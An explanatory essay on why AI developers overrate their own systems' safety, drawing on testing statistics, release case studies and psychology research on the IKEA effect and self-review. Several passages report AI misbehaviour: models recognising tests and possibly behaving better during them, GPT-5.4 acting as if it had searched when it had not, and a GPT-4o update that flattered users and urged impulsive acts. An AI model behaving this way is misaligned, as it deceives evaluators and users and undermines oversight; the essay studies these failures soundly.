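# Why developers overestimate the safety of AI systems they built themselves

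## What it means to overestimate an AI system's safety

Companies that build AI systems usually judge for themselves whether those systems are safe enough to release. They do this through a safety assessment, which is an estimate of how likely a system is to cause harm and how bad the harm would be, together with the tests and reasoning behind it. The developer is the person, team or company that built the system, either by training a model or by building a product on someone else's model. A developer's assessment of its own system is a self-assessment. The developer overestimates the system's safety when it judges the system to be safer than it is.

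The stakes are highest with AI agents, which pursue a goal over several steps using tools such as files, email, code or payments. An agent's error can go beyond giving a customer wrong information, as a faulty chatbot does, because the agent may have sent money before anyone notices.

The usual remedy for doubts about a self-assessment is an outside evaluation. An independent evaluator did not build the system, does not answer to those who did, and loses nothing by reporting bad results. Many outside evaluators are not independent in this sense. For example, a consultancy that needs the developer's fees, or its permission to run tests, could lose them by reporting bad results.

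### The steps of an assessment

A developer normally lists the harms a system might cause, tests for them, reads the results and decides whether to release the system. An error at any of these steps can make the system seem safer than it is. Early errors are hard to notice later, because nobody tests for a harm that is missing from the list.

Developers often list few of the risks their models pose. For *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (2025), Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues collected 461,181 model cards, the documentation pages for models on the sharing site Hugging Face. Only 14% had a section on risks, and about 85% of those sections had no substance, mostly because the developer had left the template unfilled. An empty section shows that nobody wrote the risks down there, but the developer may still have considered them. Developers who did name risks concentrated on technical faults such as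 bias and model limitations. This focus was reasonable, since such faults account for over half of the harms in a public database of AI incidents. But the largest share of incidents involved malicious use and misinformation, which both developers and academic researchers under-reported.

Listing what can go wrong is harder for agents. Lee, He and colleagues (2026), in *The Perils of Agency*, interviewed 35 IBM developers of agent products and found that their awareness of risk was limited by their own judgment, local knowledge and experience with earlier, non-agentic AI. A team with that background might well list rude replies and wrong answers but overlook the risk that an agent pays the same claim twice.

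*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), a study from OpenAI, gives three reasons why ordinary tests mislead: they cover too few situations, they use unrepresentative prompts, and models can recognise them as tests. The researchers asked a model to classify transcripts as tests or real use. It labelled as tests at least 98.9% of the transcripts from every group of traditional tests, compared with 5.38% of real conversations. A model that recognises a test may behave better during it than it will with customers.

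Good results can also overstate a system's safety. *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026) examines agents that operate a phone. Removing the screenshots from 200 test cases cut the average share of unsafe actions from 13.0% to 4.1%, but it also raised the share of cases in which the agents did nothing useful from 35.3% to 77.0%. The agents could no longer see the screen, and a developer who looked only at the unsafe actions would have mistaken this loss of ability for an improvement in safety.

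Developers can make the wrong release decision even when somebody has noticed a problem. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes one such case. In April 2025 the company released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. Staff had discussed sycophancy for some time, but none of the release tests measured it. The update did well on the existing tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it, but some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI gave the test results and user feedback more weight than the testers' concerns, launched the update, and began to withdraw it three days later.

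### Three forms of overconfidence

"Overconfidence" covers several different mistakes. Moore and Healy, in *The Trouble With Overconfidence* (2008), separate three.

*Overestimation* means rating one's own performance or chance of success too highly, as when a student who answered three quiz questions correctly believes she answered five. A developer who overestimates a system's safety expects less harm than occurs. For example, Williams and colleagues forecast how often GPT-5.4 would engage in "calculator hacking", in which it uses its web browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had run a search. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000, but the rate in real use was 35.2. Most of their forecasts were much better, generally within a factor of two to five, and they attribute this miss mainly to differences between the simulated setting and the real one. So a developer can overestimate safety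 because of a technical fault rather than vanity.

*Overplacement* is ranking oneself too high relative to others. For example, a company may know its own agent's safeguards in detail but have never seen a competitor's, which are equally good. The company overplaces its agent if it therefore considers the agent safer than the competitor's.

*Overprecision* is being more certain than the evidence justifies. When researchers ask people for ranges they are 90% sure contain the right answer, fewer than half of the ranges do. A developer who runs a few hundred tests and then declares near-certainty that an agent misbehaves less than once in 10,000 conversations is overprecise, even if the figure later turns out to be right.

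One of these errors can increase while another decreases. Moore and Healy gave 82 participants 18 short quizzes of varying difficulty and asked them to estimate their own scores and those of another participant. On hard quizzes, people scored 0.71 out of 10 on average and thought they had scored 1.50. On easy ones, they scored 8.86 and thought they had scored 8.64. Yet people tended to believe they had done worse than others on the hard quizzes, where they overestimated their own scores, and better than others on the easy ones.

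The proposed explanation is simple. Someone who has only a rough impression of how she did will settle on a value between that impression and what she expected beforehand:

estimate = *a* × prior expectation + (1 − *a*) × impression

The weight *a* lies between 0 and 1 and grows as the impression gets less reliable. If the quiz was harder than expected, the true score is below the expectation and the estimate falls between the two, so it is too high. People have even poorer information about others, so their estimates of others' scores stay even closer to the expectation.

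Nobody ran this experiment on AI developers, and a trivia score is much simpler than a safety record. But if the logic carries over, a developer who expects few failures and has only noisy tests to go on will overestimate safety when the system is worse than expected, which is when the error matters most. A team that thinks its system is less safe than a rival's may still think it safer than it is.

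### A refund agent with a clean record

Suppose a shop builds an agent that answers customers and pays refunds. The team runs 300 test conversations, and the agent takes no harmful action, such as paying a stranger, in any of them. How high could the true rate of harmful actions still be?

Call that rate *p*. One conversation passes cleanly with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* independent conversations all pass cleanly with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The higher the rate, the less likely a clean record. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which a clean record would turn up only 5% of the time:

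(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 300 conversations the bound is 3/300, or 1%. If the shop handles 10,000 conversations a day, the clean test is compatible with up to 100 harmful actions a day.

Medical researchers recognized before AI researchers did that a record without accidents does not rule out a serious risk. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) addressed surgeons who were reporting keyhole operations with no disasters. They took published series in which no patient had lost a limb or died from an injured major blood vessel, and calculated the highest rate of these events that each record could not exclude. Depending on the series, that rate was between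 0.4% and 12% of operations.

The figure of 100 a day is an upper bound, and it would be a mistake to treat it as a forecast. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, warn that upper bounds chosen out of caution can backfire when people use them in later decisions, and recommend using everything already known about the event. The estimate depends a good deal on the starting assumption. If every rate from 0 to 100% is assumed equally likely beforehand, the average estimate after 300 clean conversations is 1/302, or about 33 harmful actions a day. The correction that Williams and colleagues apply to zero counts, half an event in *n* + 1 trials, gives about 17.

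None of these numbers is close to zero, though. If the true rate were 0.1%, or ten harmful actions a day, a 300-conversation test would still find none about 74% of the time. To bring the 95% bound down to one harmful action a day, the team would need 30,000 conversations without a harmful action. This problem grows with the size of the deployment. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that developers typically test language models on hundreds to thousands of queries, while users send billions a day.

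The 300 tests still taught the refund team something about common failures. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, argues against dismissing such tests as a waste and calculates that 299 clean prompts are enough to keep the chance of wrongly certifying a system with a 1% harm rate below 5%. But the team has learned very little about rare failures, and it would show overprecision if it treated common and rare failures as the same.

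Even the 1% bound assumes that the test conversations are independent of one another and resemble what customers will write. Three hundred variations on a dozen scenarios provide far less information than 300 separate cases. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026), which derives more complex bounds for agents, cautions that they hold only under assumptions that audits do not test. Nubank, a bank whose support agents handle card deliveries and replacements in Brazil, has tried to check directly whether test conversations resemble real ones. In *Screen Before You Serve*, Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues (2026) note that hand-written tests cover only the scenarios someone thought to include, so they simulated customers instead. They compared 250 simulated conversations with 1,000 real ones for each of four versions of an agent, and the scores correlated highly across versions. This is good evidence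 that simulation can help choose between versions, but it gives little information about how often any one version does something rare and harmful.

### What the builder knows

With ordinary software, the refund team could also get assurance from the code. If a line of code blocks refunds above 200 euros without a manager's approval, a programmer can read it and work out what will happen to a claim for 250 euros.

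Developers do not program a language model's behaviour line by line. During one stage of training, the model produces responses, a scoring process rates them, and the developer's software adjusts the model to make highly rated responses more likely. The developer chooses what to reward and has to find out afterwards what behaviour resulted. OpenAI described how this went wrong in the GPT-4o update. Several changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, had each looked beneficial alone. The company's early assessment was that together they weakened the signal that had been holding sycophancy in check, an effect that the people who chose the changes had not foreseen.

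The refund team is even further removed from the model, because it did not train it. It mostly writes instructions in plain language, which do not constrain the model the way code would. One of the IBM developers told Lee and colleagues that an agent can break its rules, so the constraints "are not really constraints". The team can still put a hard limit into the payment system, and it can read and check that code like any other program.

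More experience with the technology does not remove the difficulty of predicting how a system will behave. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company paused internal access to one of its models after limited use revealed unwanted behaviour that pre-release tests had missed. The company concluded that "no fixed evaluation suite can anticipate every behavior".

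Developers do have one large advantage in their data. When Williams and colleagues based their forecasts on OpenAI's own recent conversations, the average error was a factor of 1.75, compared with 2.44 when they used a public collection of older chats. This advantage comes from holding the records, so an outsider with access to them could share it.

### Bias, incentives and misstatement

Suppose three teams each report 300 clean conversations out of 300. The first scored every conversation fairly and now feels certain that its agent is safe, which is an honest bias. The second found a doubtful refund two days before launch and, without quite deciding to, gave the agent the benefit of the doubt because it had an incentive to launch. The third saw its agent pay a stranger and deleted the transcript, which is deliberate misstatement. The three reports look identical, but the remedies differ.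 Reviewers from outside the team help against honest bias, and changing who gains from a launch helps against incentives. Deleted transcripts are a matter for investigators, and fraud doesn't explain why sincere people misjudge their system's safety.

Honest bias and the effect of incentives are hard to distinguish in practice. *The Amplifier Effect* (2026), on companies that grade their own cybersecurity, lists both. Respondents lean towards answers that make them look good, and lean further when a favourable answer saves them work. The developers whom Lee and colleagues interviewed prioritised risks that threatened business success and hesitated over fixes that would delay the product or make it less useful. Still, there is reason to think that bias would persist without these incentives. Moore and Healy's participants overestimated their scores on hard quizzes even though they were paid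 more for accurate predictions.

The suggestion that ordinary psychological biases would lead AI developers to overrate their systems goes back at least to 2018. In that year the AI researcher Andrew Critch drafted a list of them for a long paper on AI and human extinction. A prospective co-author asked for its removal, fearing that academic AI researchers would be too unfamiliar with cognitive science, and Critch published it only years later as *Cognitive Biases Contributing to AI X-risk*. The list has five entries:

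- the illusion of control, an inflated expectation of one's own success;
- scope insensitivity, the failure of intuition to register orders of magnitude;
- escalation of commitment, which keeps teams on a failing course;
- the mere-exposure effect, by which familiarity breeds liking;
- optimism bias, the belief that one is less at risk than one's peers.

Critch was concerned with systems powerful enough to escape human control, and chose biases that had held up when other psychology experiments failed to replicate. Applying those results to AI developers is conjecture, however, and some of the biases can also make people underestimate safety. According to the studies that Moore and Healy review, people overestimate their control mainly when they have little of it and underestimate it when they have a lot. They also exaggerate some rare dangers, such as being injured in a terrorist attack.

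Most of the list would apply to anyone who worked closely with a system for long enough. The list leaves out two effects that depend on having built the system oneself: people have trouble seeing their own errors, and they value things they made more than equivalent things made by others, which is called the IKEA effect.

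## How making something raises its maker's opinion of it

The IKEA effect is named after the furniture company, whose customers assemble much of what they buy. In *The IKEA Effect*, Norton, Mochon and Ariely (2012) tested whether assembly alone makes people value a product more. Earlier research had shown that people pay more for products they have customized, so the researchers chose products that left little room for personal taste: a plain storage box, origami folded from instructions, and small Lego sets.

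### Boxes, origami and Lego

In the first experiment, 52 students at an American university either assembled a black IKEA box or inspected an identical preassembled one. Each student then bid for the box, and the researchers drew a price at random. Only students who had bid at least that much bought the box, and they paid the drawn price. Since the bid decides whether a student buys but not what she pays, her best strategy is to bid exactly what the box is worth to her. The builders bid $0.78 on average and the inspectors $0.48. The builders also liked the box more, rating it 3.81 out of 7, compared with the inspectors' 2.50.

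In an origami experiment with 106 volunteers, people who had folded a paper frog or crane bid an average of $0.23 for it, while others who did not know who had folded it bid $0.05. A separate group bid $0.27 for frogs and cranes made by experienced folders, so the makers valued their own amateur work almost as highly as strangers valued expert work.

The makers also seem to have thought that other people would agree with them. Norton and colleagues had 14 more students fold cranes, bid for them, and guess what the average student at their university would bid. The students bid $0.19 and guessed $0.21. This matters more for self-assessment than the prices do, because a developer who expects any sensible outsider to share her view of her system has no reason to allow for bias or ask for a second opinion, as she could if she knew she was partial. However, 14 students are weak evidence for such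 an important point.

In the Lego experiment, the effect depended on the sets staying built. The researchers put 118 students in pairs, and each student bid on her own set and her partner's. Those who built their sets bid $0.84 for their own and $0.42 for their partner's. Those who received ready-built sets bid $0.32 and $0.26. Those who built their sets and then took them apart bid $0.43 and $0.29, a gap too small to distinguish from chance. Finishing also mattered. In a last experiment with 39 students, those who completed an IKEA box bid $1.46 for it, while those who had to stop two steps short bid $0.59, even though they had all the remaining parts. The $1.46 is nearly double what builders had bid for a similar box in the first experiment, which gives an idea of how much results vary in samples this small.

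### Effort, pride or ownership

One explanation is effort justification, in which people who have worked hard for something persuade themselves that it was worth the work. In a 1959 experiment, the psychologists Elliot Aronson and Judson Mills made women go through an initiation before joining a discussion group. The more embarrassing the initiation, the more highly the women rated the group, although the discussion was dull. But effort alone doesn't explain the Lego bids, because the students who built their sets and then dismantled them did not bid the most, although they did the most work.

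Norton and colleagues added that making something raises people's opinion of it only if the work succeeds, because completing a task makes them feel competent. In a companion paper, *Bolstering and Restoring Feelings of Competence via the IKEA Effect*, they found that feelings of pride and competence helped explain why people bid more for things they had made.

A rival explanation is psychological ownership, the feeling that a thing is "mine" whether or not it legally is. Sarstedt, Neubert and Barth (2017), in *The IKEA Effect. A Conceptual Replication*, tested it by having 103 German students take part in a study using rubber-band bracelet kits. Barth (2019), in *Selected Contributions to Psychological Ownership Research in Consumer Behavior*, reports that students who made a bracelet bid €1.65 on average, while those who picked a ready-made one and wrote about it bid €0.29. The makers felt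 more strongly that the bracelet was theirs, and this feeling statistically accounted for part of the difference in bids, while pride accounted for none of it. As with the Lego, bids fell when students had to take their bracelets apart. Interrupting students halfway did not significantly reduce bids, which casts some doubt on the idea that people must finish the job to value what they make more highly.

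This is good evidence that the effect exists and weaker evidence about its cause. The researchers randomly chose which students made a bracelet, but not which students felt that it was theirs. Some students may have valued the bracelet for another reason and felt possessive about it because they valued it.

In another of Barth's experiments, people designed a thermos mug and then received fake reviews, supposedly from participants in a nearby room. After bad reviews they were willing to pay somewhat less for the mug, though the drop was not statistically significant by the usual standard. They felt just as strongly as before that the mug was theirs. If developers react in the same way, a critical review might change their view of one version of an agent without weakening their attachment to the project.

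Experiments with children count against both effort and ownership as explanations for why people favour what they make. Marsh, Kanngiesser and Hood (2018), in *When and how does labour lead to love?*, had children decorate foam monsters and then rate their own monster and an identical one. Five- and six-year-olds favoured their own, but three- and four-year-olds showed no clear preference. Among 128 of the older children, those who attached ten pieces to the monster valued it no more than those who attached five. Another 64 children still favoured the monsters they had made after being told that these would have to stay on the museum wall. Marsh and colleagues suggest that from about the age of five people treat what they create as part of themselves. Neither result is decisive, because sticking on five more pieces takes little extra effort and, as the researchers acknowledge, a child may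 still feel that a monster is hers after giving it up.

The dissertation *When labor leads to persuasion* (Pelled, 2023) gives the most complete overview, a meta-analysis that statistically combines 45 studies. On average, making something raised its maker's valuation of it by 0.57 standard deviations. If valuations follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen maker would value the item more than a randomly chosen non-maker about 66% of the time, where 50% would mean no effect. But the results suggested that studies with weak effects were missing, as happens when researchers don't publish disappointing experiments. A standard correction for such gaps lowered the average to 0.38, or about 61% of the time. The uncertainty range for the corrected figure, 0.25 to 0.51, still excludes zero.

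Results varied widely between studies, and Pelled looked for reasons. Across 13 studies, making something raised people's valuation of it more where it also produced a stronger sense of ownership. Pelled found no such pattern for pride and similar feelings about oneself, but only four studies had measured them. Pelled suggests that effort may matter mainly because it makes people feel that they own the result.

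The effect also varied with what people produced. It averaged 0.63 for digital products that people customised and 0.29 for those they only assembled, with a range of uncertainty around the lower figure that included zero. A team that writes its own instructions for an AI agent is closer to customising. In studies of 3D printing, where people did little more than press a button, the average was 0.34, again with a range that included zero. Developers who have a coding model write most of their agent may be in a similar position, although the effect for 3D-printed objects did not differ reliably from the effect for other objects.

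Researchers dispute what causes this bias, and the answer affects whose judgment to distrust. If effort is the cause, the engineers who worked longest on an agent will overvalue it most. If a sense of ownership is the cause, a manager who wrote none of the code but thinks of the agent as hers could overvalue it just as much. Pride in finishing would make the bias weakest while the agent keeps failing and strongest once it works, which is about when the team decides whether to release it. Current evidence favours ownership as the cause in adults, but not strongly enough to rule out effort or pride.

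### Software features and theories

The clearest result against the IKEA effect comes from software. In *The effects of consumer participation in product construction and design*, Fink and Geldman (2017) had participants design a phone app, assemble it, do both or do neither before using it. Assembling the app didn't change how much people were willing to pay for it, and designing it made them willing to pay less. Fink and Geldman had expected software to differ from physical goods, partly because people learn how good software is by using it. If that explains the result, regular use might also reduce a developer's enthusiasm for an agent she built.

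Other experiments found that people overvalue pieces of software they have worked on. In *The Dark Side of Emotional Involvement in Software Development* (2016), Shmueli, Pliskin and Fink asked 84 engineering students to rank nine features of a remote-banking system by importance. One feature, an itemised expense report, was deliberately unnecessary. The students then did three short tasks: taking responsibility for a feature, specifying how a feature should work, and putting scrambled lines of a feature's code in order. For each task, the researchers randomly assigned them either the expense report or a different feature. The students then learned that management wanted to cut the project down, and ranked the features again.

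Students who had done at least one task on the expense report moved it from seventh place to fourth, though its average rank improved only from 5.79 to 5.23. The ten students who had worked only on the other feature moved the expense report slightly down.

The experiment is weaker evidence that *building* a feature has an effect of its own. The expense report's average rank improved by 0.66 places among students who put its code in order, and by 0.57 among students who worked on the other feature's code. The second group's ranking probably improved because three-quarters of them had specified the expense report or taken responsibility for it. So the result is better evidence for involvement in general than for the IKEA effect. The same researchers had reported similar effects with more than 200 participants in *Explaining over-requirement in software development projects* (2015). An earlier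 experiment, *Over-Requirement in Software Development* (2012), indicated that the size of the effect depends on how difficult the specification task is.

These findings suggest that overvaluation could make an agent more dangerous even if nobody misjudges a risk. Suppose an engineer on the refund team has built a tool that lets the agent change a customer's bank details. Few customers need it, and a thief could exploit it. If she overestimates the tool's usefulness, she will argue for keeping it, and the agent will have one more way to do harm.

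A claim that an agent is safe, however, is more like a theory than a box, because evidence can support or contradict it. Gregg, Mahadevan and Sedikides (2017), in *The SPOT Effect* (short for "spontaneous preference for own theories"), studied how people judge theories that they think of as their own. They asked participants to imagine a planet with two species, and a theory that one species preys on the other. For some participants the theory was their own, and for others it belonged to somebody called Alex or to nobody in particular. According to Jarrett (2017), in *Psychologists uncover a new self-serving bias*, participants then received seven facts one at a time and rated after each how likely the theory was to be true. The early facts mildly supported it and the last ones were strong evidence against it, such as sightings of the supposed prey eating dead predators. Participants gave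 up the theory less readily when it was supposedly theirs.

The effect was small, between 0.23 and 0.34 standard deviations, according to a passage from the paper quoted in Improbable Research's *Introducing the SPOT effect* (2016). But it appeared even though the participants had not come up with the theory, worked on it or staked anything on it. A company that hands a safety assessment to a new employee and tells her that the agent is now hers may therefore reproduce some of the bias it hoped to avoid. Choosing somebody modest would not necessarily help, because Gregg and colleagues found that the effect was unrelated to any of four measures of people's tendency to flatter themselves.

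Makers can still be very good judges of other people's work. Justin Berg, who studies creativity in organisations, showed this with 339 circus professionals in *Balancing on the Creative Highwire* (2016). Creators, who develop and perform acts, and managers, who select them, forecast how well new acts would do with audiences. Berg checked the forecasts against the responses of 13,248 audience members. Creators predicted the success of other people's novel acts more accurately than managers did, but they had no such advantage with their own.

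Audience approval is very different from safety, and a performer who misjudges an act finds out much sooner than a developer who misjudges a rare failure. Still, Berg's results are a reason to choose reviewers who have both expertise and distance from the system. For the refund agent, they favour someone who has built similar agents elsewhere over both the engineer who built this one and a manager who has never built any.

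### From valuing a system to judging it safe

None of these experiments measured perceptions of danger. People can love things they know are dangerous. A motorcyclist who has rebuilt her own engine may refuse to sell the bike at any price and still judge her chances of crashing accurately. To use the IKEA effect to explain why developers overestimate safety, we need a reason to think that being fond of something makes it seem less risky.

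The best candidate explanation is the affect heuristic, a mental shortcut in which people judge something's risks and benefits by their overall feeling about it. In reality, large risks and large benefits tend to go together, because few people put up with a dangerous technology that does little for them. Yet people who consider a technology highly beneficial tend to consider it low in risk, as they would if both judgments came from the same good or bad feeling.

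Finucane, Alhakami, Slovic and Johnson tested this explanation in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits* (2000). In one experiment, people judged risks and benefits under time pressure, which left less opportunity for analysis, and the inverse relation between the two became stronger. In another, people read about only the risks or only the benefits of nuclear power, natural gas or food preservatives. Reading that a technology had great benefits tended to lower their estimates of its risks. Efendić and colleagues repeated the second experiment with more than 1,500 participants in *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial* (2022) and again found that information about either risk or benefit shifted judgments of the other in the opposite direction.

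These results could also reflect reasonable inference, since someone who learns that an industry delivers great benefits might conclude that competent people run it and that it is therefore probably safer. The participants also knew little about the technologies, whereas developers have test results and logs. But developers often make release decisions in a hurry, and hurrying strengthened the inverse relation among the participants.

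If the affect heuristic links building a system to overestimating its safety, then making something must increase liking for it, and a higher price is only indirect evidence that it does. In Pelled's meta-analysis, which covers liking separately, making something raised liking by 0.57 standard deviations across 17 studies, the same as the uncorrected figure for valuation. But studies with larger effects on liking did not have larger effects on valuation, so a price experiment may be a poor guide to how much a developer's feelings will affect her view of the risks.

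The combined effect would probably be modest. Suppose, for illustration, that each standard deviation of extra liking lowers judged risk by 0.4 standard deviations. Building a system would then lower its judged risk by 0.57 × 0.4, or about 0.23 standard deviations. Correcting for unpublished studies would presumably reduce this figure further.

A modest bias can survive, however, when the evidence is too weak to correct it. For example, the engineer who built the refund agent might expect two harmful actions in every 10,000 conversations, while a colleague who had no part in it expects twenty. If they run 300 test conversations, the chance of seeing no harm is about 94% if the engineer is right and about 55% if her colleague is. A test with no harm would slightly favour the engineer's estimate but leave most of the disagreement unresolved, so whichever of them decides on the release would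 rely largely on what she believed beforehand.

No experiment appears to have tested both whether building an AI system makes people like it more and whether liking it leads them to judge it safer than it is. Researchers have extended work on the IKEA effect to chatbots and robots, which Pelled mentions alongside toys, clothes and food. But how much people like a chatbot, or what price they put on it, is different from how often they expect it to leak a customer's address. The claim that developers overestimate the safety of their systems because they built them is therefore a hypothesis based on findings about other things.

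The effect could be weaker among professional developers than in the experiments, where most participants were students who spent a few minutes on something worth a dollar or two. Norton and colleagues expected the effect to hold for expensive items but left the question open. They also thought that joint work might dilute it by spreading ownership over many people, and large teams build most major AI systems. Professional developers have seen earlier systems fail, and may have spent months watching the current one fail. But the effect could also be stronger for them, because a developer puts far more work into an agent than anyone puts into a paper crane, and her salary and reputation may depend on the agent.

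The small samples are another problem. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.38 standard deviations, an experiment needs about 110 people in each group. Norton and colleagues' first experiment had 52 people altogether, and Sarstedt and colleagues had about 19 in each of the groups they compared. Small studies that find a statistically significant effect tend to exaggerate its size, because a modest effect in a small sample can't be distinguished from chance. The bracelet makers' bids were about 1.6 standard deviations above the others', almost three times Pelled's uncorrected average.

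Researchers could test this directly by randomly assigning professional engineers either to build a refund agent from a fixed specification or to receive an identical finished one. Everyone would then read the same test records and estimate how many harmful actions the agent would take in its next 10,000 conversations. The researchers could run those conversations and see which group's estimates were closer. A third group, given the finished agent and a note saying it was now theirs, would help separate the influence of ownership from that of effort. If the effect is as small as 0.23 standard deviations, each group would need about 300 engineers, which would be expensive. Giving everyone the same test records would also leave out part of what happens in practice, where developers choose and check the tests themselves and can miss their own errors even if they aren't fond of the system.

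## Why people miss errors in their own work and code

Writers rereading their own work often miss mistakes that a stranger would notice. They know what each sentence is meant to say, so they may see the word they intended instead of the one they typed. Readers find errors more reliably in words that are hard to predict from the context, and writers can predict their own text better than anyone else can.

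Psychologists tested whether people miss errors in their own writing by having students write for half an hour about student life and proofread an essay twenty minutes later. The errors were slips such as "The best part of student like is socializing". Students found fewer of them in their own essays than in unfamiliar essays by other people. But they found more than usual in another person's essay if they had first read a correct version of it, so some familiarity helped. After a second experiment, in which students waited two weeks before proofreading, the researchers concluded that writers miss errors because they know the text extremely well, and that having written it has no additional effect.

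Other experiments found that people checked their own writing more accurately than someone else's. In one, a computer program replaced small words such as prepositions with other real words, and people caught more of these errors in passages they had written than in a stranger's. *Is Familiarity the All-Purpose Reading Tool?* describes a simpler task, in which 36 people searched for a particular letter and missed it less often in their own essay than in somebody else's. The common belief that authors are bad at proofreading their own work is therefore only partly right. How well they do seems to depend on the kind of error and on how well they remember the text.

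A typing error is easier for an author to find than a mistaken assumption, because the author knows the right word and only has to notice that it is missing. An engineer who wrongly believes that customers cannot change the email address on an order has no correct version in her head to compare with her code, so she has to question her own reasoning to find the mistake.

### Judging one's own arguments

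Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2016), in *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, tricked people into reviewing their own arguments as if somebody else had made them. They gave 237 Americans five logic puzzles online. Participants chose one of five answers to each puzzle and explained their choice. They then saw each puzzle again, with a reminder of their own answer and with another participant's answer and explanation, and could change their minds. For one puzzle, the researchers told participants they had given a different answer, and presented their real answer and explanation as the other person's.

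When the researchers described the switch afterwards, 53% of participants said they had noticed it. The rest had rejected their own argument 56% of the time. They were selective, rejecting 66% of their arguments for wrong answers and 41% of their arguments for right ones. The share of this group with the right answer rose from 41% to 62%. Part of that rise comes from the design, because each of them was in effect choosing between one right answer and one wrong one, and choosing at random would have made half of them right.

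A second experiment, with 174 people, showed how little they had examined their own arguments when first writing them. Participants gave a quick, intuitive answer, then wrote a justification and could change their answer. On the puzzle that the researchers later switched, 13% of those with a right answer changed it, as did 17% of those with a wrong one, so writing out their reasons had hardly helped them tell good answers from bad. When the same arguments seemed to come from someone else, people who missed the switch rejected 69% of those for wrong answers and 43% of those for right ones.

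This is the most direct evidence that people apply a lower standard to their own reasoning, since the arguments stayed the same while their apparent source changed. However, participants who had solved the puzzle correctly were more likely to notice the switch, so the evidence comes from the weaker half. The switch also changed more than the source, because the argument now supported a conclusion that participants thought they had rejected. Trouche and colleagues believe this disagreement matters a great deal, because people examine any argument superficially when they agree with its conclusion. If they are right, a reviewer from another team who already believes the refund agent is safe could be as lenient as the engineer who built it.

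### Why people trust their own judgment anyway

People could correct for these weaknesses if they recognised them in themselves, but Pronin, Lin and Ross found in *The Bias Blind Spot* (2002) that people mostly see them in others. They described eight biases to 24 Stanford students, including the habit of taking credit for success and blaming failure on circumstances. On a nine-point scale, the students rated their own susceptibility at 5.31 and the average American's at 6.75. Because these students might have thought themselves cleverer than the average American, the researchers asked 30 others to compare themselves with their classmates. The gap shrank but remained, with students rating themselves at 5.05 and their classmates at 5.85.

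The second group did not claim to be better than their classmates at avoiding procrastination, nerves before public speaking, or underestimating how long a task will take. Pronin and colleagues suggest that people know about these failings because they notice them, by the time a deadline passes if not sooner. People don't notice a biased judgment in the same way, because it feels to them like seeing things as they are.

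Even telling people about the bias made little difference. In another study, 79 of 91 students rated themselves better than the average student on a set of traits such as dependability and selfishness. They then read that most people overrate themselves in this way. Only 19 of the 79 accepted that an objective measure would rate them lower than they had rated themselves, and 10 thought they had been too modest. Some of the others were no doubt right about themselves, but 79 of 91 students are too many for all of them to be better than average.

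The last study put students in a position similar to that of a developer reading test results. Pairs of students took a supposed test of social intelligence, and the experimenter randomly gave one a high score and the other a low score. In 15 of the 20 pairs, the student with the high score considered the test more valid. The students in these pairs then rated, out of seven, how much the scores had influenced each person's opinion of the test. On average, those with high scores gave their partners 5.00 and themselves 3.67. Those with low scores rated both almost equally, giving their partners 3.60 and themselves 3.40. A team whose agent has just passed its tests may likewise find it easier to see why a critic would be biased than why they would be.

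These were small studies, but the main finding has held up. Chandrashekar, Yeung and colleagues (2021), in *Agency and self-other asymmetries in perceived bias and shortcomings*, repeated two of them with 969 participants in Hong Kong and the United States. People rated themselves as less biased than others by 1.00 standard deviations, compared with 0.86 originally. In the largest sample, only 109 of 621 people admitted that they might have overrated themselves. Unlike in the original studies, participants also claimed fewer everyday shortcomings than other people, though this gap was only about a third as large as the one for biases. This suggests that the original samples were too small to detect it. A developer who learns about the IKEA effect will therefore probably recognise it in her colleagues before she recognises it in herself.

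People also overrate how well they understand the things they use. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil named this the illusion of explanatory depth in 2002. *Understanding, fast and shallow* recounts that they asked participants to rate, on a seven-point scale, how well they understood how 48 things work, such as zips and can openers. Participants then wrote step-by-step explanations of four of them, answered a question that required understanding the mechanism, and read an expert's account. Afterwards, they rated their understanding lower. The overestimate was larger for mechanisms than for knowledge such as capital cities, film plots or how to cook pasta.

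*It doesn't matter if you are in charge of the trees* (Körner, Schütz and Petersen, 2024) found the illusion again in three preregistered studies with 607 participants. Power made people more confident in general but had only a small effect on this illusion, so managers may not be much more prone to it than their staff. In *Broad effects of shallow understanding* (Meyers, Gretton and colleagues, 2023), 240 people rated their understanding of six devices before and after trying to explain one of them. Ratings fell both for that device and for the others. Because people often give lower ratings the second time anyway, the researchers ran two more experiments with a control group that copied out a text instead. Trying to explain one thing still lowered people's ratings of others. The exercise may therefore make people humbler in general without showing them where the gaps in their knowledge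 are.

Expertise does not reliably protect against the illusion. According to *The Curse of Expertise* (2016), people with more education accurately judged how well they could explain things in general, but overestimated how well they could explain topics related to what they had studied. People may be confusing knowing how to operate a device with knowing how its parts produce its behaviour, a possible cause discussed in *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing*. AI developers seem particularly prone to this confusion. The refund team knows how to make its agent be polite and look up an order, and could easily mistake this for knowing what the model will do with a request nobody has tried.

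### Programmers and their own programs

Programmers suspected long ago that people are poor critics of their own code. In *The Psychology of Computer Programming* (1971), Gerald Weinberg argued that a programmer who sees a program as an extension of herself will avoid finding its errors. His remedy was "egoless programming", in which colleagues routinely read each other's code and treat errors as facts about the program rather than reasons for shame. In one of the book's stories, a programmer named Bill was having a bad day and asked a colleague to check his work, and she found seventeen errors in thirteen statements.

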